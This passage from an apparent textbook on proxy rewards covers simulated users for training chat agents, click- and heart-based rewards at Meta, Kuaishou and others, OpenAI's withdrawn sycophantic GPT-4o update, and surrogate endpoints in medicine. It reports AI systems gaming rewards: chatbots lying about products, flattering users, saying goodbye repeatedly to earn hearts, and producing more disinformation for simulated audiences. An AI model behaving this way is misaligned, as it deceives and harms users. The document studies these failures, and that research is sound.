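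Yang and colleagues' predictor has some protection against exaggeration because it reads the program itself. The citation judge has almost no protection, since it receives only a title and an abstract. Running a random sample of the experiments would reveal that high predicted scores were too high on average, but a monotone map fitted to that sample couldn't separate honest reports from exaggerated ones with the same predicted score. To tell them apart, the predictor needs evidence that the agent can't easily rewrite, such as measurements recorded by the environment.

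## Training conversational agents on simulated users and customers

Training a support agent requires someone in every rollout to describe a problem, answer the agent's questions and react to its replies. Real customers are too scarce for this, and a half-trained agent might treat them badly, so developers often train conversational agents on simulated users.

### The training loop

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj et al., 2026) uses a typical training loop. A language model plays the user and receives an *intent*, a short description of what the user wants, such as making a text more concise. It may also receive a persona, such as an instruction to be impatient. The agent receives neither, so it has to work out from the conversation what the user wants. The user and the agent take at most five turns each. Two other language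 models, which are given the intent, then score the conversation from 0 to 10, and the average score is the reward.

Other developers base the reward on a test of whether the agent completed the task, a rating by the simulated user, or a decision such as a purchase.

Even if the reward perfectly measures whether the agent completed the task, the simulator determines which situations the agent practises. If every simulated customer gives the account number in the first message, the agent won't learn to ask for it.

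### Looking ahead in a conversation

A single reward at the end doesn't show which reply helped. A developer could have a judge rate each reply immediately, but the judge may prefer a complete-looking answer to a useful question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply according to how the conversation continues. Let *h* be the conversation so far, *m* the agent's reply and *g* the user's goal. The agent and the simulated user continue the conversation *K* separate times, and the reward is the average score of the results:

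$$R(m \mid h, g) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R^*(h, m, f_k \mid g)$$

Here *f*ₖ is the *k*th continuation. The method resembles Monte Carlo labelling, except that a simulated user writes half of each continuation. To save computation, Wu and colleagues sample three continuations of at most two further turns. The score of a conversation has three parts:

$$R^* = \text{task score} - \min(\lambda \times \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{engagement}$$

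The task score compares the result with a known solution, for example by running tests on code. The second part penalises long conversations. In the coding tasks the penalty per token, λ, is 0.0005, so 1,000 tokens subtract half a point. A language model rates engagement from 0 to 1.

In one example, the user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The original model guessed the details, removing common words the user wanted to keep, and its final code was wrong. The trained model first asked what the user needed, then wrote code that passed every test. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the guess. Both first replies scored zero on a test of the code, since the guess was wrong and the question contained no code. The look-ahead reward was much higher for the question.

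Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. They then asked 201 people to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with the original model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or the trained model. Each conversation had at least eight turns. Training raised user satisfaction by 17.6%. People using the trained model spent 10.4% less time than those using the original and 15.6% less than those using the instructed model. With the trained model, 56.9% rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% with the original.

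The trained model also asked too many questions. One participant complained that it asked for information they had already given. In a separate test, a version trained on coding tasks asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

### Building a simulated user

The simplest method is to prompt a chat model to act like a user. Wu and colleagues prompt the model to make vague early requests and occasional spelling mistakes. But developers train chat models to be helpful and clear, so they tend to write polished, complete messages. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) ran three detectors of artificial text on simulated conversations. When GPT-5.6 Sol was prompted to play the user, only 10.2% of conversations got past at least one detector.

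Another method is to fine-tune a model on real dialogues to predict the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Suh and colleagues did this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Such simulators sound more natural, but Gul and colleagues found that they often stray from the task or stop before stating everything the user wants.

Gul and colleagues therefore trained a simulator with rewards for both staying on task and fooling a detector. The simulator is also a policy that learns from a predicted reward, so it too can over-optimise. With a fixed detector, it reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. Retraining the detector every 25 steps made this harder. Of the final simulator's conversations, 46.2% met the standards for both naturalness and staying on task, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier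 specialised simulator. The naturalness standard was lenient because a conversation had to fool only one of the three detectors.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, compare each simulated reply with what the same person really wrote. A judge gives a score *s* from 1, if the real reply seems far more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

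$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

so the simulator gains nothing from scores above 5. The cap is there because early versions learned to seem more human to the judge than the real replies did. In a test with 360 people, participants chose the simulated reply over the real one 57% of the time for chatbot conversations and 50% for Reddit discussions. A perfect imitation would get 50%, so the chatbot result may mean that the simulated replies fitted people's expectations of human writing better than real ones.

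Users don't always say what they think of a reply. Someone who gets an incomplete answer may just rephrase the request. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators to write a hidden evaluation before each message, with the user's thoughts, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the assistant followed instructions, and a short note on any criticism or praise. To create training examples, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro read WildChat conversations and infer what each user thought, so the simulators learned from another model's guesses rather than users' own ratings.

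### Comparing simulated ratings with real ones

Naous and colleagues then tested the ratings on 909 conversations in which people had worked with an assistant on mathematics or a document and rated the assistant. The simulators rated each turn, and the table shows the rank correlation between a simulator's average rating and the person's.

| Size of the simulator | Prompted | Trained with hidden evaluations |
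|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 12 billion parameters | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 27 billion parameters | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The improvement came mostly from document writing, and for the largest model it could be due to chance. By the formula used earlier for research forecasts, a correlation of 0.40 corresponds to picking the better-rated of two conversations about 63% of the time. This figure may overstate how useful the ratings are for group-relative training, because the test compared conversations across different people and tasks.

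Naous and colleagues also used the ratings as rewards for an assistant with 1.5 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged what share of the requirements the assistant met in a benchmark of real users' requests, but no people tested the trained assistants. Training raised this share from 28.8% to 41.4% with the hidden ratings, 41.1% with the same simulator and a separate judge, and 40.5% with ratings from a prompted simulator. The differences between the three methods are about as large as the variation between repeated tests of the same assistant. The clearest advantage of the hidden ratings was that they required less than half the computation of a separate judge.

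### Where simulated users differ from people

Prompted simulators can make an agent's job too easy. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an agent built on GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, where it has to use tools and talk to a user. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real users, but 82.4% to 84.4% when leading chat models played the users. With two small models that had no training as simulators, its success rate was about 15 points lower than with real users. With specialised simulators, it was within 10.3 points of its rate with real users.

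Phan and colleagues identified 13 behaviours that make real users harder to help, such as keeping some of their criteria to themselves, changing their requirements as they go along, or not answering a clarifying question. They found these behaviours in conversations where people had reported their own reasons and reactions. They then trained a simulator to show each behaviour in customer-support scenarios, rewarding it for doing so naturally and at a suitable moment. The simulated customer still had to stick to the facts of the case, so it could withhold an order number but not invent one.

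Simulated shoppers can also be too easy to influence. In *CustomerSim* (Pruksachatkun, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays a shopper with fixed preferences and dealbreakers and talks to an artificial sales agent. A decision counts as correct if the shopper buys a recommended product that meets its requirements, or leaves without buying when none does. GPT-5.6 Sol decided correctly in 73.1% of conversations and Claude Opus 4.8 in 72.3%. The sales agent's tone led some simulated shoppers to buy unsuitable products and others to reject suitable ones.

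Pruksachatkun and colleagues also compared the simulated shoppers' language with dialogues between real shoppers and salespeople. Only 37% of the real shoppers' sentences were grammatically complete, compared with over 90% for both leading models. Real shoppers tended to start with a general request and reveal their requirements gradually. Claude Opus 4.8 gave more requirements in its first message than real shoppers did, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave fewer. Asking one small model to write more like a person made its language more realistic but reduced its share of correct decisions from 42% to 25%, so a developer who judged simulators by style would have chosen the less accurate version.

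This benchmark tests whether a model follows its instructions, not whether its purchases match those of real people. Real shoppers change their minds, and a good salesperson can sometimes persuade them. To use simulated purchases as a reward, a developer would need to know whether the simulator responds to persuasion as much as real customers do. The benchmark contains no real purchases to compare against.

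### From simulated users to real people

Suh and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulator matters by training copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant and changing only the simulated user. All the simulators in the table came from the same 14-billion-parameter language model. In the WildBench benchmark, language models grade assistants' replies to requests from real users. The last column comes from a study in which 283 people worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns and chose between two assistants' replies at each turn.

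| Simulated user during training | Win rate over the original assistant on WildBench | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Prompted, with real opening messages | 59.9% | not tested |
| Prompted, with varied personas | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real dialogues | 68.4% | 58.1% |

People showed no clear preference for the assistant trained on the simplest prompted user (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%), but they preferred the one trained on the fine-tuned user (54.3% to 61.8%). When they compared the two trained assistants directly, they chose the one trained on the fine-tuned user 57.3% of the time.

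A developer who tested the assistants only on the prompted user would have missed this difference. In that test, the assistant trained on the prompted user improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, and the assistant trained on the fine-tuned user scored 88.7. When tested on the fine-tuned user, they scored 72.9 and 82.5, respectively. The gap between the assistant trained on the fine-tuned user and one trained on a prompted user also grew as conversations went on. Testing an agent on a simulator it was not trained on is therefore an easy way to find some of these failures.

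Using larger language models for the prompted user brought no significant improvement, but a larger fine-tuned user helped. Increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the WildBench win rate from 67.9% to 75.0%. The choice of simulator made a large difference in creative writing but no significant difference in mathematics or coding.

These results seem to conflict with CollabLLM, whose simulated user was also only prompted but whose trained model did better with people. Suh and colleagues closely followed Wu and colleagues' design for the human study, so the writing tasks probably don't explain the difference. However, Wu and colleagues used a different simulator and a larger assistant. They also rewarded each reply by looking ahead in the conversation and comparing the result with a known solution, while Suh and colleagues relied on judges' scores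 for the whole conversation. A prompted user may be good enough if another part of the reward measures the result, but no experiment has tested these differences separately.

Phan and colleagues trained agents with either GPT-5.5 or their own simulator as the user, then tested them on nine other simulators. The agent trained with their simulator scored higher on all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. They raised this average to 31.1 by having another model read the simulated user's private thoughts and write a note on how the agent could have replied better. Training then gave more weight to the words in the agent's reply that the note made more likely. The agent did not need the notes after training. The researchers did not test the agents with people, so they would not have detected a weakness shared by all nine simulators.

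### Ratings before and after the consequences

Even a realistic simulated user can give a misleading rating if it has no information yet about the outcome. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, people gave two chatbots almost the same immediate ratings, but the one trained on ratings given after the purchase was much more useful.

Let *s* be the true state of the world, such as which features a television has, and let *z* be the shopper's state of mind after the conversation. The shopper's utility *U* depends on both, since *z* determines what the shopper buys. Ratings before and after the consequences then estimate two different averages:

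$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

Here *b*(*z*) is what the shopper believes about the world, which the chatbot can influence. *P* is the distribution used to simulate the outcome, and it doesn't depend on what the chatbot said.

Suppose the shopper needs 8K resolution and no television in the shop has it. A purchase that meets the requirement at the lowest price scores 1, an unsuitable purchase scores −1 and no purchase scores 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that one television has 8K and the shopper is 90% sure this is true, the shopper's expected score before buying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a score of 0, so immediate ratings reward the lie. A simulated outcome would reveal the lower resolution, so the lie would score −1.

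The method still works if the simulation makes some errors. If it wrongly reported 8K in 20% of cases, the average reward for the lie would still be only 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. But if it reported 8K for most televisions, training would reward the lie again. The method stops the chatbot from influencing the prediction, but it doesn't correct a bias already in the simulation.

Liang and colleagues used a language model with 70 billion parameters to play the shopper and simulate the outcomes. When they trained the chatbot on immediate ratings, its ratings rose but the shoppers' average utility fell below zero. Training with simulated hindsight raised both. In the test with people, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings produced an average utility of −0.16, which was worse than if participants had bought nothing, while the one trained with simulated hindsight produced 0.43.

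The effect extended beyond shopping. On a benchmark that tests whether models avoid making things up, a chatbot trained only on the shopping task improved from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight ratings but scored 0.43 with immediate ratings.

The human test covered only ten scenarios with prewritten chatbot replies, and renewals are harder to simulate than these purchases. Unlike a television's resolution, a customer's decision to renew depends on what the chatbot says, so the simulator has to predict it from the conversation. This again gives the agent a way to influence the prediction.

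### Competing for simulated audiences

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Each of the three settings had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. For each training item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 different personas, who commented on the messages and chose one. The model learned to imitate the message that the majority preferred, and in a second version of the training it also learned to predict the comments.

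After comparing GPT-4o's accuracy with human judgements, they then used it to check the messages for harmful content. The table shows results for the second version of the training. The original model would win 50% of choices against itself.

| Setting and harm | Model | Simulated choices won against the original | Harmful messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, false claims about products | Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
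| | Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across the two models, harm increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after training.

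The paper's abstract reports these results as relative increases and sometimes combines figures from different models or training methods. For example, it pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these two Llama figures come from different versions of the training. The 14.0% is a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, about three more in every thousand, which could easily be due to chance. The increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, about 31 more in every thousand, is much stronger evidence.

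In the election and social media tasks, simulated audiences supplied both the reward and the measure of success, so the results don't show that the messages would win real votes or followers. For sales, El and Zou also asked people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the same share as the simulated audience did. Nobody bought anything, but the simulated buyers predicted people's stated preferences well in this case.

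The simulated buyers decided from the pitch alone and never found out whether its claims were true, so the model lost no reward for a false claim they didn't notice. Rewarding a model with predictions of what people will choose can therefore encourage deception even when the predictions are accurate.

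## Predicted business results as rewards in deployed systems

Companies with widely used products have records of what millions of people clicked, rated and bought. They can fit a reward model to those records, train a language model on its scores, and then test the trained model on real users.

### Meta's advertising text

Meta's advertising software includes a tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The advertiser can use up to five versions, edit them or ignore them. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they trained the model behind this tool on predicted clicks.

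Their data came from advertisers who had written several versions of the text for one advertisement. The image, title and target audience stayed the same, so a difference in click rate should mostly reflect the text or chance. Meta's system also chose which version to show, however, so the versions may have reached somewhat different people. From these records, the researchers formed about 7 million pairs and fitted a reward model *r* that predicts which text in a pair gets the higher click rate:

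$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

On new pairs, the model was right only about 57% of the time. Chance explains some of the errors. With a click rate of 3% and 2,000 views per version (the fewest in the data), the difference in click rate between two versions has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the worse text often gets more clicks.

The researchers then used PPO to train AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on the predicted score minus two penalties. One was for moving away from the starting model and the other for length, because the model tended to write too much. The predicted score rose reliably, but after a certain number of steps the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. To decide when to stop, the researchers used a second reward model fitted to different data and a small number of human ratings.

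The live test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate selected advertisements. The researchers measured the click rate on all the advertisements each advertiser created to get an immediate response, including those without generated text. AdLlama raised this rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 13% for the increase, so the test is good evidence of an improvement, but its size remains uncertain.

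Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their text, but they didn't create more advertisements. Meta's system favours the versions that perform best, so part of the gain may have come from having more versions to choose from. The experiment measures the effect of offering advertisers the trained model, which may differ from the effect of better writing alone.

### What clicks leave out

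Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the click rate stands in for the real goal, which is purchases. They used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a steady signal. A rough formula shows how much this matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a relative change *d* in a rate *p*, each group in an experiment needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,(1-p)}{p\,d^2}$$

independent observations. For a 6.7% change in a click rate of 3%, this is about 115,000 views. If one view in a thousand led to a purchase, the same relative change would need about 3.6 million.

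The published results cover clicks, views and the number of advertisements, but not sales, returns or trust in the advertiser. More clicks need not mean more sales. If 1,000 views bring 31 visitors and 10% of them buy, a more intriguing text might bring 33 visitors of whom 9% buy, and sales would fall slightly. A click also comes before the customer can discover that a claim was false, so predicted clicks have the same weakness as El and Zou's simulated buyers. Meta's tool has some protection because an advertiser must approve each text before it is published.

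The Chinese video company Kuaishou has decided, for now, not to train the model that writes its phone notifications on predicted clicks. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *PushGen*, fitted a reward model that picks the more clicked of two notifications for the same video about 74% of the time. People often click when a notification mentions a celebrity or a specific number, and the researchers found that training on predicted clicks could amplify this preference until the writing model invented details. They therefore use the reward model only to choose among finished texts. In a live test lasting several days, the click rate on the replaced notifications rose by 14% and the number of daily users by 0.067%. The company had also changed the writing model, so these gains can't be attributed to the reward model alone.

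Choosing among texts can also over-optimize the predicted score if each round of writing builds on the last. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes marketing emails that a language model repeatedly refined to raise a predicted score. The reward model fitted to the main data predicted the largest gain, 0.330, for the second round. A second reward model, fitted to separate data, predicted gains of 0.355 for the first round, 0.221 for the second and 0.160 for the third. All of these gains are predictions, but the disagreement between the models gave the developers reason to stop after one round.

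### Predicted heart reactions

Users of Meta's AI assistant can add a heart to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts, which about 0.1% of replies receive. To give the model enough examples, they raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data to 10%. The model's average prediction for the original assistant was 2.2%, roughly twenty times the real rate, but it ranked replies well, with an AUROC of 0.85. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of them trained to earn hearts, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests.

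Han and colleagues then trained three versions with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, giving predicted hearts a different weight in each version. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Rise in predicted hearts | Rise in actual hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
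| 0.1 | 18% | 9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The predicted rises are within the margins of error of the actual ones, so the predictor still worked reasonably well after training. But users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. A more accurate predictor of hearts would not have prevented this, because the problem was using hearts as the goal.

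Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were associated with continued use. Users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point larger share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation comes from users of an assistant that had not been trained to earn hearts. The researchers published no retention figures from the live test, so nobody outside Meta can tell whether the extra hearts came with more use.

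### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI does not describe how it calculated this reward. But training produces replies that no user has rated, so a model presumably had to predict the ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It calls this an early assessment and has published no experiment that removes only the ratings. The ratings probably contributed to the flattery, but how much is unknown.

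OpenAI's offline tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison also seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

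Measuring whether users came back would not have revealed the problem either. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that, according to four employees, users in the live comparison were more likely to return to this version daily. Complaints about flattery began as soon as everyone had the update. One possible reason for the difference is that people who judge a single reply enjoy the compliment without noticing that the model praises everything.

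OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Neither of its accounts includes measurements of long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy and said it would block releases over behaviour problems even when live comparisons look good.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update was available for only a few days, so it can't explain crises that lasted weeks or months. OpenAI replaced it with a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. These reports show harms that ratings can miss, but they don't show how many cases resulted from training on ratings.

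### Sales and support agents

The latest results for a sales agent come from a test of Javo, which the company AISO Boost operates. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes training Javo on 190,000 pairs of messages that sellers had sent at similar points in past conversations. In each pair, the preferred message came before a sign of progress, such as a booking or a stated intention to buy, and the other came before the conversation stalled or the customer left. The training therefore rewards messages that precede early signs of a sale, and a message can get credit for a customer who would have bought anyway.

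The company tested the agent on 100 websites for 153 days. It randomly assigned visitors to Javo, to an agent built on GPT-5.2 with the same tools, or to no agent. Some sites also had human sales staff. Compared with no agent, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% (95% interval 5.1% to 14.9%), after subtracting refunds and cancellations up to 30 days after the test. Customers returned about 4% of orders with or without the agent, and complaints did not increase.

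Separate training on the shops' rules probably helped. A version without it scored slightly higher with simulated customers (7.13 out of 10, compared with 7.01) but completed 58% of tasks in a test of following shop policy, compared with 73% with the training. The revenue estimate deserves some caution because Tannenbaum runs the company that sells the agent, and because the paper gives the same total of 8.2 million visitors for an analysis of 85 sites as for one of all 100.

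The carmaker Li Auto waits for real sales instead. Zhang (2026), in *SalesLoop*, describes a model that ranks potential customers so that sales staff know whom to call first. Each month, the company updates the model using the conversions of the previous 30 days. For a customer at rank *k* who converts after τ days, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}\left(1-\frac{\tau}{30}\right)$$

and customers who don't convert give a reward of zero. In a 160-day live test, conversions rose by 4.7% in one province and 8.7% in another.

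Zhang also explains why models that predict past sales well can disappoint in use. A customer may have bought because a salesperson made a special effort, so sales records reflect the staff's work as well as the customer's interest. Developers still have to choose a sensible reward when they use observed outcomes. Under this formula, a sale on the thirtieth day gets no reward. A sale to the customer ranked 1,000th gets about a tenth of the reward for an equally fast sale to the customer ranked first, so the model gets little credit for buyers it had underrated.

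The food-delivery company Keeta trained its support agent on corrections of its mistakes rather than on predicted satisfaction. In *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model inspected the agent's real conversations and wrote a correction for the first wrong decision in each failed one. Over five rounds, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. User satisfaction rose from 4.6 percentage points below that of the previous agent, which was built on GPT-5.4, to 1.7 points above it. Because the agent was not trained on satisfaction, these ratings were a more independent test than hearts were for Meta's assistant. The main published results cover failures, satisfaction, speed and cost, but not whether customers kept ordering.

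### Forecasts of long-term use

Recommender systems, which choose what a user sees next, have the same problem of delay. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) examines which early behaviour predicts later use of Pinterest, an image-sharing service. The study looked at people who had been active on at most one day a week. About 4% of them were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, and a model predicted which people would be with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.70.

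Saving images and exploring related ones in depth predicted more use later. Shallow browsing across many topics no longer seemed to do so after the researchers adjusted for how many images each person had seen. They then trained the recommender to favour images that led to deeper activity. In live tests of three to four weeks, this increased the number of weekly users by about 0.1%.

Another reward penalised images that people opened and closed within a second without doing anything useful afterwards. Overall results on the home page improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were returning less often. For them, even a visit of half a second to a second often led to further activity. The researchers shortened the limit to half a second for this group, and in a month-long test the trends in daily and weekly use were positive for both groups.

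Spotify uses a more explicit forecast. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a model that predicts how strong a listener's habit with a piece of content will be, whereas an earlier model predicted only whether the listener would briefly play it.

Even an accurate forecast of long-term use may be a poor measure of benefit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people already struggling may have used it more, but their frequent use would not be a sign that the product was helping in either case.

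### Outcomes beyond the end of a test

A randomised field test shows how real people respond, which simulated customers can only approximate. Random assignment also lets the company attribute a difference in outcomes to the new model rather than to the kind of people who use it. But the result applies only to the outcomes the company measures and the period in which it measures them.

If the support company ran a 70-day test, as Meta did, the test would end before any customer who joined during it reached the 90-day renewal decision. Even a 153-day test would include decisions only from customers who joined in the first 63 days. The company could estimate the missing decisions with a *surrogate index*, which combines several early measurements into a forecast of a later result, but this estimate would also be a prediction.

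Rare harms are hard to detect even when they appear quickly. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. By the formula above, a test would need about 570,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase, and the company would have to be looking for those signs.

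## Surrogate endpoints in drug approval

It can take more than ten years to learn whether a cancer drug helps people live longer. Regulators therefore sometimes approve a drug because of an earlier result, such as shrinking tumours, and find out later whether patients lived longer. They have done this for decades, and medicine has the longest record of decisions based on predicted outcomes.

### Approval before the outcome

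An *endpoint* is a result that a clinical trial uses to judge a treatment. In cancer trials, the most important one is usually *overall survival*, the time from joining the trial until death from any cause. A *surrogate endpoint* is an earlier measurement used in its place. Two common surrogates are the *response rate*, which is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, and *progression-free survival*, the time until the disease gets worse or the patient dies.

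In 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced *accelerated approval* for drugs that treat serious conditions and fill an unmet need. The surrogate endpoint only has to be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*. The company must then run a *confirmatory trial* to check that the benefit is real. If it is, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one; otherwise, the company can withdraw the approval or the FDA can revoke it. The FDA granted 333 such approvals up to June 2025, according to its *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025).

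### Why correlation is not enough

Researchers often propose a surrogate because patients who do well on it also live longer. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) explains why this is weak evidence. It describes an analysis of 12 trials in which 11,955 people with breast cancer received treatment before surgery. Patients in whom surgeons found no remaining cancer had relapses and other serious events, including death, at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.44). But a treatment that cleared the cancer in more patients did not reliably prevent more relapses. Across the trials, the treatments' effects on clearance explained only about 3% of the variation in their effects on later events (95% interval 0% to 25%).

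Buyse and colleagues call the first relationship *individual-level surrogacy* and the second *trial-level surrogacy*. They give several reasons why the two can differ. A treatment may affect survival without acting through the surrogate, for example by causing a lethal side effect. A less aggressive tumour may be easier to clear and less likely to return, whatever the treatment. Doctors may give stronger drugs to patients whose cancer remains, which narrows the gap in outcomes between them and patients whose cancer cleared.

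An outcome predictor can have the same problem. Its accuracy in ranking a company's past conversations is individual-level evidence, but the company needs to know whether a new version of its agent that raises predicted renewals also raises actual renewals. Han and colleagues ran something close to a trial-level test when they compared predicted and actual heart reactions across ten versions of Meta's assistant.

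### The Prentice criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Let *T* be the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the true outcome. The *Prentice criterion* requires that

$$P(Y \mid S, T) = P(Y \mid S)$$

Once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment they received should not improve our prediction of the outcome. For example, two patients with the same blood pressure should have the same chance of survival whether a drug or a change of diet produced it. The surrogate must also help to predict the outcome.

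If the surrogate and the outcome are both yes-or-no results, the criterion implies that

$$\Delta_Y = \Delta_S \times \big[P(Y{=}1 \mid S{=}1) - P(Y{=}1 \mid S{=}0)\big]$$

where Δ is the difference that the treatment makes to the probability of a good result. Suppose a drug brings blood pressure under control in an extra 30% of patients, and patients with controlled blood pressure are 10 percentage points more likely to survive. The drug then raises survival by 3 points, and nobody has to wait for the deaths to know it.

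Few surrogates are likely to meet this standard, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes as very high and probably unrealistic. Testing the criterion requires data on the true outcome, which don't yet exist for a new drug. Results from older drugs may not carry over to a drug that works differently. The criterion concerns averages, so it can hold even when the treatment harms some individuals, as *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) shows with a constructed example.

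### The surrogate paradox

A drug can improve a surrogate that itself improves survival, and still lower survival. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reproduces an artificial example about a drug for irregular heartbeats. The table applies the example's probabilities to 1,000 patients of two types. Fragile patients die if their heartbeat is irregular, while nearly all robust patients survive either way.

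| | 300 fragile patients | 700 robust patients | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular heartbeat without the drug | 294 | 14 | 308 |
| Regular heartbeat with the drug | 237 | 693 | 930 |
| Alive without the drug | 288 | 686 | 974 |
| Alive with the drug | 232 | 693 | 925 |

In this example, the drug causes 49 extra deaths, even though it triples the number of patients with a regular heartbeat and a regular heartbeat raises the chance of survival by 30 percentage points on average. The drug corrects the heartbeat of robust patients, who hardly benefit, and disrupts it in 57 fragile patients who needed it to be regular. A surrogate can therefore mislead even when, as here, the treatment affects survival only through that surrogate.

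The Prentice criterion fails here because treatment strongly predicts survival even when a patient's heartbeat is known. Among patients with an irregular heartbeat, 97% survive without the drug and only 10% with it. A researcher who had measured only heartbeats would conclude that the drug was very successful, though survival data would reveal the problem immediately.

The paradox can also arise more simply, when a drug's direct harm outweighs its benefit through the surrogate, as Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*.

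### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

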